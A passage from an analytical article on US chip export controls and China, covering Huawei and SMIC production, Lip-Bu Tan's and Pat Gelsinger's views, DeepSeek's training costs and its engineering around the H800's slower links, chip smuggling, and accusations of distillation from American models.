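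Until then, China's advanced output depends on the ASML machines it already has. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had a reason to give a low estimate because he was defending a policy, but a low estimate is also consistent with the shortage of machines. Design & Reuse reported that December that Huawei had been making its Ascend accelerators on N+2, the process before N+3, so its AI chips used an older process than its phone chips.

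Chip production is likely to spread beyond SMIC. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, and that this will make sanctions on SMIC alone less effective. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) takes this prediction seriously and concludes that controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC down.

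**Usable computing power** matters most to an AI company, and it depends on much more than Chinese factories. Chinese developers also use legally imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that they can even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. China can therefore be far behind in making chips but less far behind in using them, as long as those foreign sources stay open.

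### Lip-Bu Tan's different answer

Gelsinger's successor at Intel, Lip-Bu Tan, sounds much less sure of the American lead. In October 2026 Nikkei Asia asked him whether Chinese chips could catch up with American ones in five to ten years. He said he did not think the gap was that large today, according to *中美芯片差距有多大？* (2026) ("How big is the US-China chip gap?"), a summary of the interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Israeli technology site CTech reported that he had suggested much the same earlier in the year, when he pointed to the depth of Chinese engineering.

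Tan did not say which gap he meant. If he meant finished chips, a lag of three to five years might seem small to him. His answer is much harder to reconcile with the state of Chinese lithography, which he probably knows about, since he runs a company that buys EUV machines.

Lip-Bu Tan also has chips to sell in China, which gives him a reason to be polite about Chinese industry. His personal ties to China go further than Intel's. Reuters found that he had invested in hundreds of Chinese technology companies, and in August 2025, after President Trump demanded his resignation, he promised to give up his holdings there (China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026)). Gelsinger had the opposite incentive in 2024, because Chinese customers would keep needing Intel if the gap stayed wide. But outsiders could check the reason he gave for his estimate,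 and on EUV it has held up well.

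## What did he conclude from DeepSeek, and does the evidence support him?

In July 2023 Gelsinger thought the United States had already won the AI race. Near the end of his Aspen Security Forum session, Clemons asked whether China had many people like Andy Grove, the former Intel chief who had mentored Gelsinger for 35 years. According to the transcript, Gelsinger replied that China now produces far more engineers than the United States, yet "not a single one of the great breakthroughs in AI today" had come from there. He credited the open and "chaotic" way Americans do research. "Our system won this race," he said. "We already won it."

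Gelsinger's remark about breakthroughs was fair at the time. CSIS considers DeepSeek the first Chinese lab to show breakthroughs at or near the frontier of foundational AI research, and dates the earliest of the lab's key papers to May 2024. But Gelsinger had treated a lead as permanent. Eighteen months after the remark, he publicly thanked DeepSeek for reminding the industry how engineering works.

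### What he posted

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

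Gelsinger posted three lessons on X that day. TweakTown's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger buys the dip with NVIDIA stock* gives the full text:

- "Computing obeys the gas law." Making it much cheaper expands the market, so investors were "getting it wrong".
- "Engineering is about constraints." The Chinese engineers had limited resources and "had to find creative solutions".
- "Open Wins." DeepSeek would "help reset the increasingly closed world of foundational AI model work".

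In a longer LinkedIn post, he explained the gas comparison by saying that computing expands to fill the space that money, power and cooling allow, according to *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger bought NVIDIA stock dip amid DeepSeek sell-off* (2025). NDTV reported that he also recalled the computer scientist Donald Knuth telling him that Knuth did his best work when resources were tightest. He announced, "Today I'm an Nvidia and AI stock buyer". When someone on X asked whether he would work with DeepSeek if he still ran Intel, he answered "yes".

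Gelsinger also chaired Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. "My Gloo engineers are running R1 today," he told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger's startup chose China's DeepSeek instead of OpenAI*. Gloo could use o1, OpenAI's comparable model, only through OpenAI's service, but it could download R1 and run it anywhere. Gelsinger stood to gain if two of his lessons were right, because his Nvidia shares would rise with demand for chips and Gloo would benefit from good models that were free to download.

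Gelsinger did not ask Washington to drop the controls, and praising engineers for coping with a chip shortage doesn't commit him to ending it. Neither his X post nor his follow-up of 3 February, which Nenni (2025), in *Pat Gelsinger*, reposted on a chip industry forum, mentions the controls, and press reports of his LinkedIn post quote nothing from him on the subject. Reporters made the connection themselves. Colvin (2025), in *Ex–Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger sees 3 reasons for optimism*, added a sentence about export controls right after Gelsinger's words on constraints, and NDTV put "export restrictions" into its paraphrase. Their reading is natural, since the controls were an obvious reason for a Chinese lab to be short of chips.

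Later evidence supports his first lesson. CSIS reported within months that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, arguing that cheaper training leads companies to spend more because they put the savings into smarter models. In July 2026, Gelsinger said in WIRED's *This Former Intel CEO Wants to Jumpstart Moore's Law With Light* (2026) that chipmakers had hoped in 2024 to reach a trillion dollars by 2030 and now expected to get there in 2027.

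### Was DeepSeek 10 to 50 times cheaper?

Gelsinger told TechCrunch that "all evidence is that it's 10-50x cheaper in their training than o1", though he conceded that outsiders would never have full transparency. OpenAI has not published o1's training cost, so outsiders can't check the ratio directly.

DeepSeek's side of the comparison comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek built R1. Training it took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips:

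- 2.664 million hours went on the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).
- 119,000 hours taught it to handle longer documents.
- 5,000 hours went on final tuning.

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million. It used 2,048 chips, so the whole run would have taken about 57 days.

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from the size of the model and the amount of training text.

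The dollar figure covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek's own report says that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek* that it also leaves out the engineers' pay and the computing needed to turn V3 into R1. NDTV still gave roughly the same sum as the cost of R1. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers, nearly 300 times as much. Those servers did plenty of other work, so that isn't the cost of R1 either. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms supposedly need.

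If DeepSeek's $5.576 million is 10 to 50 times less than the cost of o1, as Gelsinger claimed, then o1 cost between $56 million and $279 million. That gap would be surprising, because CSIS describes DeepSeek's savings as a continuation of existing trends. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold each year, and judges DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which were about half a year old. At Epoch AI's rate, half a year reduces the cost by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). DeepSeek may have improved faster than the trend, but much of the claimed gap probably comes from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with OpenAI's much wider spending.

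### How DeepSeek worked around a slower chip

The H800 was one of two accelerators that Nvidia altered to satisfy the October 2022 rule. It calculates about as fast as the banned H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek employees, describes how they designed the model around the slower links.

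A common way to train a large model is to split each multiplication among the chips in a server. The chips then have to exchange partial results constantly, which works badly over slow links, so DeepSeek avoided this method in training. Instead, it gave different chips different layers of the model and passed the results from one chip to the next.

V3 is also a "mixture of experts". Its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for any one token. As a result, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts sit on different chips, so data for each token has to move between them. Without further optimization, the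 chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation.

DeepSeek reduced this delay in two ways:

1. **Overlapping the work.** A method called DualPipe feeds data into the assembly line from both ends, and lets a chip calculate on one batch while another batch is in transit. Suppose a step needs one second of calculation and one second of communication. Done in turn, they take two seconds, but with perfect overlap they take one.
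2. **Limiting the travel.** Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 specialised experts, which are spread over eight servers. In the worst case it would have to cross the network between servers eight times, and that network is even slower than the H800's reduced links. DeepSeek allows each token to visit at most four servers. It sends one copy to each, and the faster links inside the server do the rest.

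In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, Gelsinger said DeepSeek's engineers "tunneled through the stack", meaning they worked down through the layers of software until they understood what the hardware was doing, then fitted their algorithms to it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* supports his description, since it describes customised low-level instructions for moving data between Nvidia's chips.

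Only some of these savings are a response to export controls, though. The clearest case is DeepSeek's decision not to split multiplications within a server, which it made because of the reduced links. But networks between servers are a bottleneck in American data centres too. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic on any chip, and so does DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones for most calculations, which in theory doubles their speed.

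### Did scarcity help Chinese AI?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers know they can't succeed just by adding more hardware. The controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese AI. When China can eventually make its own advanced chips, it will also have efficient algorithms to run on them.

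DeepSeek's technical papers support the first part of this argument, because they show engineers solving problems caused by a restricted chip. But the shortage was milder than the argument implies. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and Nvidia's sales there exceeded $9 billion in the year after the first rule, although that total includes chips with little use in AI. By mid-2022, High-Flyer also had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips available. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, according to CSIS.

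High-Flyer had another reason to care about efficiency. Its business includes high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily on getting the most out of their computers so they can react to news a few billionths of a second before their competitors. CSIS sees the influence of this background in DeepSeek's methods, and reports that leading American AI labs recruit from the same industry. DeepSeek might well have been unusually efficient even without export controls.

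DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the chip shortage as a hindrance. *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

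Efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. FAI compares them to a trick that lets a car go ten times as far on the same fuel, which would make oil reserves more valuable. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers, and CSIS found that some were already adapting its techniques in early 2025. FAI accepts that scarcity forced DeepSeek to look for efficiencies, but points out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power to become more inventive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called DeepSeek "a fast follower, not leading the pack" and said that Chinese access to computing power remained quite restricted (Goldman, 2025).

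Gelsinger's sentence about constraints is therefore correct in a limited sense. Scarcity changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and they did that work very well. Brookings's argument depends on the stronger claim that Chinese AI ended up better than it would have been with unlimited chips, and there is little evidence for that. A lab with ten times as many H800s could have used nearly all the same methods and trained a larger model.

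### Smuggling and distillation

Chinese companies could cope with a shortage of chips through better engineering, but they could also buy restricted chips illegally or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Gelsinger's posts did not discuss illegal purchases or distillation, and both make it harder to tell how much of Chinese labs' success came from their own inventiveness.

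Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the chip-sale limits became stricter. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for smuggled chips while Chinese companies could buy H800s legally. By 2026 the trade was enormous, if the 1.5-gigawatt estimate by Nanos and colleagues is right. An H100 needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the estimate would mean about a million chips. That would be almost 500 times the number that trained V3 and five times what the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. Newer chips draw more power, so the real number may be lower. The US government has been more cautious, and Hassett made his promise of tighter controls conditional on confirmation.

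Whether DeepSeek used illegal chips is disputed. SemiAnalysis claimed in 2025 that the company and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, and some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. DeepSeek would have reason to hide this. But V3's design suits the H800's slow links so well that CSIS accepts a model of its quality could be trained on those chips alone. The engineering that Gelsinger praised is probably genuine, even if the company also had hardware it did not disclose.

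The argument over distillation began almost as soon as R1 came out. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

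In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The method is indeed common, and it is not illegal in itself. DeepSeek, for example, openly distilled its own R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

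Distillation is only partly a response to the chip shortage. It saves computing power, so a lab with few chips has more reason to use it. But learning from a stronger model also takes less work than working out the same things independently, so a Chinese lab with plenty of chips would probably do it too. Limits on chip sales can't prevent it, because the stronger model runs on American computers.

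In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. That lag is not obviously different from the half a year or so that CSIS found in early 2025. FAI had predicted that the American hardware advantage would grow as China's stockpiled chips aged and Nvidia released better ones. If it has grown, it has not yet made the gap between models much wider. This is some evidence against the controls' effectiveness, but not a clean test, because Chinese labs have also had smuggled chips, rented chips and American models to learn from. It also doesn't show that scarcity helped, since the labs might have caught up completely if they could have bought whatever chips they wanted.

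### What he wanted by 2026

Gelsinger still admired DeepSeek's engineering in 2026, but he wanted the United States, not China, to lead in foundational models. When he joined Playground, he had said he wanted to extend American leadership and spread AI's benefits evenly. In July 2026, Joel Khalili of WIRED asked him whether these aims might become incompatible, now that Washington was using export controls and interventions in model releases as leverage. "I don't view those in dissonance," Gelsinger answered. He preferred American leadership because he wanted the models to be "based on our values", and he called the competition "a race we want Western nations to win".

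He didn't say whether the controls help to win the race. But he now described it as unfinished, three years after telling the Aspen audience that it was over.

His preference for American models is also hard to reconcile with his third lesson, on openness. In his February 2025 follow-up, he called openness the most critical of the three lessons because people need to be able to check whether a model is accurate and moral. But a company that wants the best open-weight model in 2026, as Gloo did in 2025, will probably end up with a Chinese one. Gelsinger told WIRED that he wants to know what closed models are trained on and to see them rigorously benchmarked, and that the government should step in if the industry does not review them itself.
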